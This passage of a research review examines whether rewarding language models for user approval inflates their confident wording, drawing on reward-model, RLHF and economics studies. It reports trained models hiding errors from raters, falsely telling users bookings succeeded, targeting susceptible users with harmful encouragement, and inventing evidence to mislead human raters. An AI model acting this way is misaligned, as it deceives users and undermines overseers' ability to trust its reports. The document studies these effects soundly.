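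All five reward models made this mistake significantly more often than not. Fein and colleagues used questions on general knowledge, mathematics and academic subjects, and changed only the answers' opening words. When only the right answer was hedged, the reward models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. Developers also use reward models to choose the best of several replies, and a biased model would sometimes choose a confident wrong reply over a hedged correct one.

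This is stronger evidence than the Arena votes because the content of the answers stayed the same. But it comes from tests that used a fairly strong hedge and open reward models with at most eight billion parameters (the numbers set by training). Large developers' reward models are private and may behave differently.

### Removing the penalty for hedges

Fein and colleagues also found a way to reduce the bias without retraining the reward model. A reward model converts each prompt and reply into a long list of numbers, called activations, and calculates the score from them. The researchers collected the activations for many answers in both hedged and direct wording. They averaged the activations for each wording and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in activation space that roughly represents the effect of hedging an answer.

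They then removed that direction from the activations of every new reply. If h is the list of activations and p is the direction, scaled to a length of one, the corrected list is

h − (p · h)p.

The term p · h measures how far the activations point in the hedging direction. The subtraction removes that part, and the reward model calculates its score from the rest.

After this correction, all five reward models penalized hedges less. They still scored direct answers higher on questions where they had ranked the unhedged answers correctly, but now scored hedged answers higher on questions where they had ranked them wrongly. The original penalty had hidden this useful link between how a model scored hedges and how accurately it ranked the answers. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

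The correction was less reliable for explicit confidence ratings. The researchers attached "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers, much as Leng and colleagues had done with numerical scores, and measured whether each reward model favored higher ratings on questions it got right. For one reward model, removing the directions linked to these ratings raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For another, which had started with the highest correlation of the five, full removal cut it from 0.35 to 0.13, while removing half left it unchanged. The correction can remove real information about whether an answer is right, so a developer would have to adjust its strength for each reward model.

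The reward for flattery was harder to remove than the penalty for hedges. When Fein and colleagues added a user's wrong suggestion to questions that the reward models could answer, the models favored the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement couldn't fix this without causing other problems, such as lower scores for agreeing with users who were right. The penalty for hedges therefore seems to be the simpler flaw, and a developer who corrects one shouldn't expect the other to disappear.

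Fein and colleagues corrected the scores but didn't train a chatbot on them, and such training might not stop a chatbot from making unhedged assertions. In an experiment at Meta, Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from a chatbot's reward model so that it could no longer reward them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of training. The researchers concluded that the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Nobody has shown that unhedged assertions persist in the same way.

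### AI judges

Many developers now use a language model instead of human raters to compare replies, because it is much cheaper. Datta and Baitalik (2026), in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, tested whether such a judge penalizes hedges. They used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave it the correct answer to each question along with the replies.

A pilot with 80 replies suggested a large penalty for hedging. Grading replies one at a time, the judge accepted 95% of correct assertive replies but only 60% of correct hedged ones. Datta and Baitalik then read the errors and found that some hedged sentences were unnatural or ambiguous, especially in Hindi. They rewrote the templates and built a much larger test from 320 factual questions in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. On this test, the judge accepted 99.8% of correct assertive replies and 99.9% of correct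 hedged ones.

The pilot apparently measured a reaction to bad sentences that looked like a reaction to doubt. Other tests of hedging could go wrong in the same way, because adding a hedge to a finished sentence can easily make it clumsy.

The judge still favored assertive wording when it compared two replies, even though its instructions were to choose the more correct one or declare a tie.

| Replies compared | Assertive reply wins | Hedged reply wins | Tie |
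|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged correct, assertive wrong | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

When the judge could see the correct answer, it almost never let a confident tone outweigh an error. But when both replies were correct, it almost always chose the assertive one, although a tie was the obvious verdict. When both were wrong, it usually declared a tie, giving the hedged reply no credit for its warning. A model trained on these comparisons would gain by dropping its hedges when it was right and lose almost nothing by dropping them when it was wrong.

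This matters because RLHF usually starts from comparisons, and a developer who checked the judge by having it grade replies one at a time would have found no bias. But the result comes from a single judge and very short answers. Datta and Baitalik point out that an assertive reply looks more like the reference answer, so the judge may have been matching formats. They don't claim that it would prefer assertive wording in longer conversations.

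Unlike the AI judge, the reward models tested by Fein and colleagues had no answer key, and an added hedge often led them to pick a wrong answer over a right one. Giving the judge the correct answer seems to prevent such errors, but not the preference for assertive wording when two answers are equally good.

### Clicks and continued chats

Live users' reactions are the approval signal closest to the one the argument describes, because they come from people who asked the questions and may act on the answers. The two best-documented cases show that rewarding a model for these reactions can go wrong, but neither shows that it makes the model sound more confident.

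In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users, and withdrew it within days. By OpenAI's account, the changes in the update together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. OpenAI's pre-release checks also included no specific test for flattery. The account doesn't include any measurement of how certain the model sounded or whether it hedged less.

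In the second case, Nie and colleagues at Meta trained separate models to predict whether a user would give a reply a thumbs-up or continue the conversation. The predictions agreed well with the reward model based on trained annotators, so they looked like a cheap source of extra reward. But the researchers decided that training a chatbot directly on them was unsafe, for four reasons.

- Users seldom gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question early in a conversation and saved it for the concrete answer that followed. The thumbs-up model therefore favored long answers over questions.
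- Users often clicked at the end of a conversation, when chatbots tend to say things like "thank you" and "have a good night". The thumbs-up model learned to favor flattery.
- The balance of positive and negative reactions differed between activities, such as romantic role-play and making images. A model could predict reactions by recognizing the activity, without assessing the reply.
- The models relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation and too little on the latest reply.

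A failed release also made the team wary of optimizing too hard for any learned reward. The reward model scored the replies of the chatbot's twelfth version above its predecessor's on 70.7% of user prompts, an unusually high figure. But in a live test, one of Meta's two measures of engagement barely changed and the other fell by 2.9%. The team afterwards treated win rates above 65% as a warning sign. It kept the predictions of users' reactions only as extra scores for choosing which replies to train on.

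Meta's problems were mainly verbosity and flattery. The team tracked reply length, lists, emojis, positive sentiment, preachy tone and needless refusals, among other things, but none of its listed measures for replies covered confident wording. Its annotators also ranked replies by how engaging they were, which suits a social chatbot but is weak evidence of how people judge factual answers.

The finding about clarifying questions is the most relevant to the argument. Asking what the user means signals that the model doesn't yet have enough information to answer. If users click only on concrete answers, training on their clicks could teach the model to guess instead of asking. That would discourage one way of showing doubt, but the finding doesn't show whether users would prefer "It's Nouakchott" to "I think it's Nouakchott".

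In an experiment by Xu and colleagues, people were more satisfied with an AI that expressed uncertainty appropriately, which suggests that some users would reward a well-placed hedge. A company with millions of users could find out whether its own users do by randomly showing them hedged or unhedged versions of the same answers and comparing the clicks. Meta already ran week-long randomized tests for each new version of its chatbot, but these compared whole models and changes in training, so they can't isolate the effect of a hedge.

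## Why rewarding acceptance weakens the link between wording and knowledge

If the first three premises hold, training can reward a model for assertive wording and change its tone without changing its answers. Whether its guesses then sound as sure as known facts depends on the fourth premise, which concerns how often people catch errors and how large the penalty is when they do.

### When assertive wording pays

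Consider a simple reward. An answer that a user accepts earns one point, and an answer that the user ignores earns nothing. If an accepted answer is wrong and someone catches the error, the reward drops by L points. Let p be the chance that the answer is right, d the chance that someone catches an accepted error, and a(s) the share of answers in style s that users accept. The expected reward is

a(s) × [1 − L × d × (1 − p)].

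The part in brackets is the average value of one acceptance. When it is positive, the style that users accept more often earns more, and by the first premise that is the assertive one. When it is negative, each acceptance loses points on average, and the hedged style does better because fewer users act on it. The bracket is positive whenever

p > 1 − 1/(L × d).

If L × d is 1 or less, assertive wording pays on every answer that has any chance of being right.

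For example, suppose users accept 90% of assertive answers and 60% of hedged ones, and a caught error costs five points.

| Chance the answer is right | Chance of catching an error | Reward if assertive | Reward if hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| 40% | 10% | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 50% | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| 40% | 50% | −0.45 | −0.30 |

When people catch one error in ten, L × d is 0.5 and the assertive style always scores higher. When they catch half of the errors, L × d is 2.5 and the assertive style scores higher only if the answer has more than a 60% chance of being right.

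The threshold doesn't depend on the acceptance rates. A small advantage in acceptance pushes training in the same direction as a large one, but less strongly, so a developer who wants to preserve hedges has to raise the penalty or catch more errors. When users approve an answer within seconds, d, the share of errors caught, is very low. Keeping the threshold at 60% while catching one error in ten would require a penalty of 25 points.

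The formula also assumes that people catch errors equally often in both styles. That is optimistic, because in the weight-guessing experiment people with a confident adviser bought less feedback. If users caught 50% of hedged errors but only 30% of assertive ones, the assertive style would earn more reward in this example at every value of p. Users would accept more of its answers and also miss more of its errors.

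Even with more checking than that, this reward teaches hedging poorly. Below the threshold, the reward is highest for whatever users accept least, so a refusal, which scores zero, scores higher than a well-judged "maybe". Scoring rules avoid this problem by grading the confidence an answer expresses.

### How training shifts the wording

The reward shows which style training will favor but not how far it will go. That depends partly on the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and the ideal result of training with this penalty has a simple form. As *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives, each reply's new probability is proportional to

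starting probability × e^(reward/β),

where β is the weight of the penalty. Now take one answer in two wordings, and call the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities the log-odds of the assertive style. Training changes it by a fixed amount:

new log-odds = starting log-odds + (reward gap)/β.

If nobody catches an error, the reward gap in the earlier example is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 for every question, however hard. With a penalty weight of 0.1, training adds 0.3 / 0.1 = 3 to the log-odds of assertive wording, which multiplies the odds by about 20.

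A hypothetical model faces two equally common kinds of question. It gets 90% of the easy ones right and 40% of the hard ones, so its overall accuracy is 65%. At first, it answers 80% of easy questions assertively but only 30% of hard ones, so its wording reflects the difference in accuracy.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions answered assertively | 80% | 99% |
| Hard questions answered assertively | 30% | 90% |
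| Accuracy of assertive answers | 76% | 66% |
| Accuracy of hedged answers | 51% | 45% |
| Assertive wrong answers, per 100 answers | 13 | 32 |

Training doesn't change the model's knowledge, and it still gives 35 wrong answers in every hundred. But the number of those wrong answers that are hedged falls from 22 to 3, so an assertive answer is now barely more reliable than any of the model's answers picked at random.

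The link between wording and knowledge remains, though, because training multiplied the odds of an assertive answer by the same factor on easy and hard questions. Those odds are still about nine times higher on easy questions, and the few remaining hedges are slightly better warnings than before. But the difference users can see in how often answers are assertive has shrunk from 50 percentage points to 9. Halving the weight of the drift penalty would shrink it to about half a point. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, give 0.001 as an example of a weight so low that training leaves effectively one kind of reply. The drift penalty only slows this process. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the pressure toward a single outcome comes from maximizing expected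 reward itself.

Real training only approximates this ideal, but some evidence supports the mechanism. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes the same kind of training and focuses on flattery, but its central theorem covers any trait a reply can have. For each of many prompts, the researchers used public reward models to score 64 replies that agreed with a user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The researchers then had a model write several replies and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more replies increased flattery on the prompts where agreement scored higher and reduced it on the others.

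Using a reward model to choose among several replies would affect confidence in the same way, without retraining. If the model above wrote four replies to each hard question and the reward model always scored assertive ones highest, the share of assertive answers would rise from 30% to 76%.

Shapira and colleagues' analysis also suggests a possible defense. In a reward model fitted to raters' choices, a few lopsided losses can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose one assertive reply in ten contains a blatant error and loses to a hedged reply 99% of the time, while the other nine each win 60% of the time. Assertive replies still win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average score is slightly lower than hedged replies'. Light training on these scores would therefore make the model hedge more.

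Stronger training would reverse this. With a penalty weight of 0.1, it would nearly eliminate assertive replies with blatant errors and make other assertive replies much more common, including any with errors the raters missed. Occasional severe penalties can therefore teach a model to avoid the errors people notice while still stating the others as fact.

### How good the model looks to a rater

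Suppose a rater learned to interpret the model's wording before the model was trained on user approval, and still assumes that assertive answers are right 76% of the time and hedged ones 51%. Because the trained model rarely hedges, the rater would estimate its overall accuracy at about 75%, although it is still 65%.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) calls this kind of result *deceptive inflation*. A trained model shows it if, compared with a reference model, it looks better to the rater and the rater also overestimates it by more on average. The definition depends on what the rater ends up believing and doesn't require the model to intend anything.

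In the main example, an assistant installs software while a rater reads the log. The assistant can redirect error messages away from the log. If the log doesn't mention a program, the assistant might never have tried to install it, or the installation might have failed and the assistant hid the error. If the rater thinks hiding is unlikely, a log that doesn't mention the program looks better than one with an error, so training rewards the assistant for hiding errors. This incentive disappears if the rater is suspicious enough. In simulations, the assistant stopped hiding errors at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted.

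When a model states a guess without hedging, the rater sees no sign of doubt and has to decide whether the model had none or left it out.

Lang and colleagues also prove that when training on a rater's limited view produces a model that isn't the best possible, the model must show deceptive inflation, "overjustification", or both. Overjustification means sacrificing real performance to make a good impression, for example by printing long logs that the user didn't want. A rater who is too suspicious can cause it, so suspicion isn't a complete remedy.

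### What rational listeners would believe

The overestimate disappears if the rater reasons perfectly and knows exactly how the model behaves. Lang and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic, but it is standard in the economics of *cheap talk*, meaning messages that are free to send and that the listener can't verify. A model's expressions of confidence fit that description when nobody checks its answers, since "definitely" is as easy to write as "maybe".

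Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied an expert who advises a listener with somewhat different interests. They found that the expert can credibly say only which of several ranges the truth lies in. The closer the expert's and listener's interests are, the more the expert can convey.

In a standard version of the model, which Wolitzky (2024) teaches MIT students in *Lecture 4*, detail disappears quickly. Suppose an adviser's chance of being right is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, and the adviser wants listeners to overestimate it by 15 percentage points. Then at most two messages are credible, "below 20%" and "above 20%", which listeners take to mean 10% and 60% on average. An adviser at exactly 20% would like listeners to believe 35%, which is equally far from 10% and 60%, so the adviser gains nothing by switching messages. Any finer scale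 would fail because advisers near the top of one category would claim to be in the next. If the adviser wants listeners to overestimate by 25 points or more, no message is credible.

In the extreme case, a speaker always wants a "yes". If assertive wording won more acceptance, this speaker would use it for everything, and rational listeners would learn to ignore it. Wolitzky notes that every equilibrium is uninformative in this case, an outcome economists call "babbling".

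As a result, users can accept fewer of the model's answers and miss out on reliable ones. Take a user who acts only on answers that are at least 70% likely to be right. Before training, this user would have acted on the example model's assertive answers, which made up 55% of the total. After training, assertive answers were right only 66% of the time, so a user who knew this would act on none of them, including those with a 90% chance of being right.

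Comparisons are an exception. *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2010) shows that even a very biased expert can make credible statements that favor one thing at the expense of another. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller who has two products and earns the same from either, and a buyer who will take at most one. If the seller says nothing, the chance of a sale is 1/2, but saying which product is better raises it to 2/3. The buyer can believe the seller, who has no reason to push the worse product.

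By the same logic, a model rewarded for total acceptance could credibly say which of its claims was most likely to be right. With ten claims, Chakraborty and Harbaugh's result would in principle let it reveal almost everything about how the claims compare, but not how reliable they are overall. This gives some reason to ask a chatbot to rank its claims from most to least certain, since it can't put them all first. Comparisons could be credible even if some claims earned more reward than others, as long as the reward didn't depend on which claims were true and users knew about the bias and allowed for it. But Wolitzky doubts that such equilibria are robust, because a speaker who is indifferent between messages might follow a slight preference unrelated to the truth.

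Penalizing exaggeration is another way to restore credibility. In *Truth and Deception* (2026), full communication is impossible when lying is free, but even an extremely small cost of lying makes it possible. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, counts random checks with penalties as such a cost, but his result is less hopeful when the scale has a maximum. Speakers still exaggerate, and those near the top all send the same few messages because they can't exaggerate any further. Confidence also has a maximum, since nobody can be more than 100% sure. Kartik's result therefore suggests that penalties would make weak answers easier to recognize, but that the strongest wording would still cover a range of good and middling ones.

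### Whether users' distrust would stop the process

This process might seem self-limiting. Once users learn to discount confident wording, it should no longer win their acceptance, and training should stop rewarding it.

People can discount inflated language. In *Communication in context* (Casella, Kartik and colleagues, 2018), one participant promised another a share of $10 but didn't have to keep the promise. When two people competed to be chosen, the average promise in the laboratory rose from $4.90 to $5.90, but neither the amounts they handed over nor the amounts recipients expected rose significantly. Recipients got no feedback between rounds, so they must have worked out from the situation that promises would be inflated. However, they knew the rules of the game, while few chatbot users know how a model's developer rewarded it.

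Even users who know how much to discount confident wording may still prefer assertive answers. In the two-question example, assertive answers were 25 percentage points more accurate than hedged ones before training and 21 points more accurate afterwards. Further training never brings the gap below about 20 points, because the few remaining hedges still come mostly from hard questions. A fully informed user would trust assertive answers less than before but still more than hedged ones, so assertive wording would keep much of its advantage.

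Partial distrust can increase exaggeration. Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, consider a speaker who wants to raise listeners' estimates by a certain amount, when some listeners believe every message and the rest correct for any exaggeration. On a scale with no maximum, the speaker exaggerates by the desired amount divided by the share of believers. To raise estimates by 5 points, the speaker exaggerates by 10 if half the audience believes everything and by 25 if only a fifth does. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, point out that the skeptics then work out the truth, while the exaggeration badly misleads the believers.

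Competition makes it hard for any one developer to stop. Suppose every model behaves like the trained one in the example, and one developer then makes its model hedge on all hard questions and answer all easy ones assertively. Its assertive answers are now right 90% of the time, but users who judge it by its rivals assume 66%. The model loses acceptance on every hard question it used to answer assertively, and gains almost nothing on easy questions until users learn to judge it separately. That could take a long time, since people learn little about an adviser's reliability without feedback. Kartik finds the same problem in his model, where listeners who expect exaggeration underestimate a speaker who tells the truth.

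Even if the reward gap closed, the lost hedges might not return. GX-Chen and colleagues show that when two replies earn the same reward, training leaves their relative probabilities as they were in the starting model. A developer who restarted training from the original model would therefore recover its hedges, but one who started each round from the latest release would keep the inflated wording.

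## What happened when models were trained for approval

An ideal test of the argument would reward a model when users accept its answers, and measure both its wording and its internal confidence before and after training. Most published experiments do only part of this. Some measure stated confidence or hedging, but use rewards that are only loosely related to acceptance. Others reward something close to acceptance but count false claims instead of hedges, and many use other language models in place of users.

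### Confidence scores before and after RLHF

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, compared two models with their earlier versions. One had been trained with ordinary RLHF and the other with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and told each model to rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 10. The earlier versions gave a range of scores, while the later ones gave mostly high scores.

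The researchers then looked for a cause in the reward models. They took pairs of replies from a standard test, one better and one worse, and attached a random high confidence score (7 to 10) or low confidence score (0 to 3). When two copies of the same reply differed only in this score, the reward models favored the copy with the high score, even if the reply was the worse of its pair. A language model trained on such rewards would get higher rewards by claiming high confidence in everything.

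Leng and colleagues conclude that ordinary RLHF worsened calibration, but in their own results for Meta's Llama3-8B, calibration mostly improved. Across six sets of questions and two ways of prompting, the model's calibration error fell in nine of twelve comparisons. On school mathematics problems with step-by-step reasoning, the error fell from 0.44 to 0.26 because accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. Assuming the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence on these problems was already above 98% before RLHF and almost 100% afterwards, so it could hardly rise. In Mistral-7B, the other model they trained, the error rose in most comparisons, but by less than 0.02.

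They also tried two repairs. The first gives the reward model extra training on replies with confidence scores attached, so that it learns to prefer a high score on the better reply and a low score on the worse one. The second leaves the reward model alone. It removes the stated confidence from the reply, gets the reward model's score r for what remains, and compares r with m, a running average of recent scores. If the stated confidence is s, on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward becomes

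r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5).

Suppose the average score is 3. A reply that scores 4 gets a reward of 5 if its stated confidence is 100% and 3 if it is 0%. A reply that scores 2 gets a reward of 1 at 100% confidence and 3 at 0%.

The table shows the results for Llama3-8B on the everyday-knowledge questions, without step-by-step reasoning. The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 would mean stated confidence is no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

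| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Right answer scored above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 72% | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 76% | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| RLHF with retrained reward model | 77% | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| RLHF with adjusted reward | 77% | 0.05 | 0.58 |

Both repairs made the model exaggerate less without hurting its accuracy or much changing its scores on tests of general conversation. But neither helped its confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones on these questions, and the effect on the other sets was mixed. The adjusted reward formula may be partly responsible. Because the adjustment grows in proportion to s, the reward is always highest at 0% or 100%, so the model never gains by reporting a well-judged 60%. The repair also uses the reward model's score as a stand-in for correctness, and a convincing wrong answer can score above average.

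All these results concern numbers that a model gives on request. A model that answers "10" when asked for a score might still write "I think" in ordinary conversation, and Leng and colleagues didn't count such hedges.

### Whether hedges disappear

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing decoupling. It examined Llama models that an earlier project had trained for immediate user satisfaction in a simulated online shop. A customer who can see only the products' prices asks the assistant about a feature, such as 8K resolution. The researchers gave the assistant information that the cheapest product had the feature, information that it lacked the feature, or no information either way. Another language model then classified what the assistant told the customer. The table gives the percentages for Llama-3-8b before and after training.

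| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature was present | Said it was unknown | Claimed it was absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5 → 97.8 | 8.8 → 1.0 | 3.7 → 1.2 |
| Nothing either way | 20.9 → 84.5 | 62.3 → 9.7 | 16.8 → 5.8 |
| Feature absent | 11.8 → 67.9 | 26.3 → 6.3 | 61.9 → 25.8 |

After training, the assistant rarely admitted that it didn't know. Its internal belief, which the researchers estimated from token probabilities, changed less than its claims did. The assistant asserted much more than before, especially when its internal belief was low, which is consistent with its claims decoupling from its beliefs.

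Measuring internal belief matters because training can raise a model's internal confidence as well as the confidence it expresses. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's token probabilities became steadily more concentrated as it trained against a reward model. That could mean the model became surer of its facts, or only that it settled on one way of phrasing its replies.

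The shop experiment has a different weakness as a test of confident wording. After training, the assistant was less likely to say that a feature was absent when it had no information, with such claims falling from 16.8% to 5.8%. If training had simply rewarded sounding sure, they should have become more common. The assistant had learned to give customers good news, which is closer to flattery than to stating its own best guess too firmly. Liang, Hu and colleagues also found more "weasel words" after training, vague qualifiers such as "may help" and "in some cases". A seller can use these apparent hedges to make a weak claim hard to dispute, whatever the seller believes.

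*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) tracked wording in far more detail, but with a different reward. The researchers trained Gemma-4 4B, a small Google model, to argue about moral dilemmas taken from classic novels. The model wrote eight arguments for each prompt, then compared them in pairs and judged which argued better. The reward came from these judgments, not from user approval. The model's preferences were still similar to people's. On a separate collection of arguments, when it chose the same winner in both orders of presentation, human raters had preferred that argument 78.5% of the time.

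The researchers measured 101 features of wording and layout, comparing the model's answers on its first and second pass through the dilemmas. "Must" and "should" became much more common, by about one standard deviation, or a quarter of one after adjusting for the length of the answers. The reward favored these words more strongly than any other feature. Concessions such as "though" and "even if" became rarer, but "may" and "might", which also express doubt, became more common.

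The new style carried over to everyday advice. The share of replies that gave advice indirectly fell from 25.5% to 6.2%, by the trained model's own scoring. The drop was smaller, at 10.6 percentage points, when scored by a larger model that was not involved in the training. The trained model's accuracy at identifying the moral of a fable also fell, from 56.5% to 53.4%.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also got the original model to give direct advice without any training, by putting four example answers in the prompt, which cut indirect replies to 0.1%. This supports the argument's third premise, since the model could evidently already write decisively and needed only a push to do so. However, "you must tell her" expresses an obligation, and sounding sure about an obligation isn't the same as overstating the odds that a fact is true.

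Training for approval can also push models to sound less confident. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) took 96 answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. They changed phrases like "there is" to "there appears to be" and added openings such as "Based on the visual information in the image", but kept the claims about the image the same. Three AI judges, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, gave the altered answers higher scores and marked slightly fewer of them as describing things that weren't in the picture.

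This preference carried over to a trained model. In a large set of comparisons labelled by AI judges, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. After DPO on these comparisons, LLaVA used 2.3 times as many hedges as before, and used "seems to be" 4.1 times as often. The first experiment can't separate the effect of the hedges from that of the added openings. But the training result is clear evidence that preference training, which makes a model adopt whatever style its raters reward, doesn't always make its wording more assertive.

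More hedging may not help users, though. Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues interpret the change as copied style rather than better grounding in the image, so the extra hedges may not appear on the details that are doubtful.

### Human raters and wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment with human raters. Training made wrong answers more convincing, although this seems to have come mainly from arguments and evidence. The experiment used two small models from 2023 and early 2024. One answered two-option questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The other wrote short programs.

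For the reading task, the researchers trained one version of the model against a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments, and another against a reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena. No large collection of human judgements existed for the programs, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. They chose this reward because raters in a pilot had mostly checked programs by writing a few simple tests.

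The researchers then hired 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each reading answer, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes to judge each program. The raters earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of a model had produced an answer. The table's last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval, percentage points | Wrong verdicts by raters | Wrong answers that raters approved |
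|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters approved more answers after training in all three cases, while the share of correct answers hardly changed. Carelessness doesn't explain this, because raters used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. On the reading task, they also became more likely to approve a wrong answer with 100% confidence.

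Wen and colleagues read the answers and the raters' comments to find out what had changed. Before training, the reading model often contradicted itself or invented irrelevant evidence. After training, it gave consistent arguments for its choice, supported by made-up quotations and statistics that raters found persuasive. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the raters' simple tests but failed the full set.

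The experiment didn't include a count of hedges, and the printed examples suggest that the framing of the verdict stayed the same. Many answers begin with "I think Answer A is right" or "I think Answer B is right" both before and after training. The experiment therefore supports the broader claim that rewarding apparent correctness can produce persuasive errors, but it provides little evidence that the training removed expressions of doubt. The raters also worked under time limits, and would presumably have caught more of the errors with an hour and a full set of tests.

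### Simulated users

A model trained directly on users' reactions could also learn to treat different users differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and some of Google's Gemma-2 models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from language models playing the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model on the ones with the highest and lowest ratings, then repeated the process.

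In one setting, users wanted to give in to a harmful habit, such as drug use, and liked replies that encouraged them. The model learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training. When only 2% of users responded this way and the rest preferred sound advice, the model learned to encourage the 2% and still advised the others sensibly. It identified the 2% from background information in its prompt, even when that information didn't describe them as gullible.

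Models could learn to target confident wording in the same way, although Williams and colleagues didn't measure it. If some users reward unhedged answers and others reward honest doubt, the highest-scoring model would hedge only for the second group. Its average rate of hedging might look reasonable, while the users most easily swayed by a confident tone would see no hedges. Standard tests could miss this. When 2% of users rewarded harmful replies, the trained model scored no differently from the original on tests of flattery and toxic language.

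In another setting, users asked the model to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that only the model could see. Because users disliked hearing about the error, the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. This was worse than stating a guess without a hedge, because the model had information showing that the booking had failed.

The researchers tried to prevent such behavior by having GPT-4o mini discard harmful conversations before each round of training. In the booking setting, the trained model stopped lying about whether bookings had succeeded and began talking users out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In the setting with harmful habits, adding safety examples to the training data did little, even when they made up three quarters of it.

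*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) repeated three of these settings with 11 models and a different training method. Half of its simulated users rewarded harmful replies. Larger models learned less harmful behavior than smaller ones when the prompt presented the model as a therapist, but more of it when the prompt presented the model as a general assistant or when users asked about politics. The largest model had 14 billion parameters and none was a recent release, so today's leading models might respond differently to the same rewards.

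Their analysis of the rewards is more directly about wording. Using 15,636 replies to simulated users who rewarded harm, they estimated how features of the text affected the reward, holding the reply's harmfulness constant. Cautious phrases lowered the reward in all three settings, and in the two advice settings they had the largest effect of any feature. That fits the worry that training on approval makes models sound too confident, but most of these phrases are warnings about what might happen, such as "before making" and "consequences". Only a few, such as "may be", could express doubt about a fact. The analysis also covers only what the simulated users rewarded, not whether the models became less cautious during training.

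The political setting shows why lists of words can mislead. "However" and similar words raised the reward, although Eshuijs and colleagues had expected them to lower it because the users wanted agreement. Many replies mentioned the opposing view first and then explained why the user was right, so words associated with balance were used to support one-sided answers.

### Competition for customers and voters

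A purchase or a vote is a stronger sign of acceptance than a click. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to win over simulated customers, voters and social media readers. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o mini chose between them while playing 20 different people. The researchers then trained the model on the messages the majority preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

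Their main figures suggest that small gains came at a high price:

- A 6.3% gain in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing.
- A 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric.
- A 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behavior.

The gains are percentage points above an even split between the trained model and its untrained version, so 6.3% means the trained model won 56.3% of comparisons. The increases in deception are relative, and the starting rates were often very low. The sales and election figures pair the gain from one training run with the harm from another. The table instead puts the two results from each run together.

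| Task, model and training | Comparisons won | False or misleading messages |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama, choices only | 56.3% | 2.28% → 2.41% |
| Sales, Llama, choices and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen, choices only | 50.1% | 0.91% → 1.43% |
| Elections, Llama, choices and comments | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen, choices only | 52.4% | 5.70% → 6.97% |
| Social media, Qwen, choices and comments | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |
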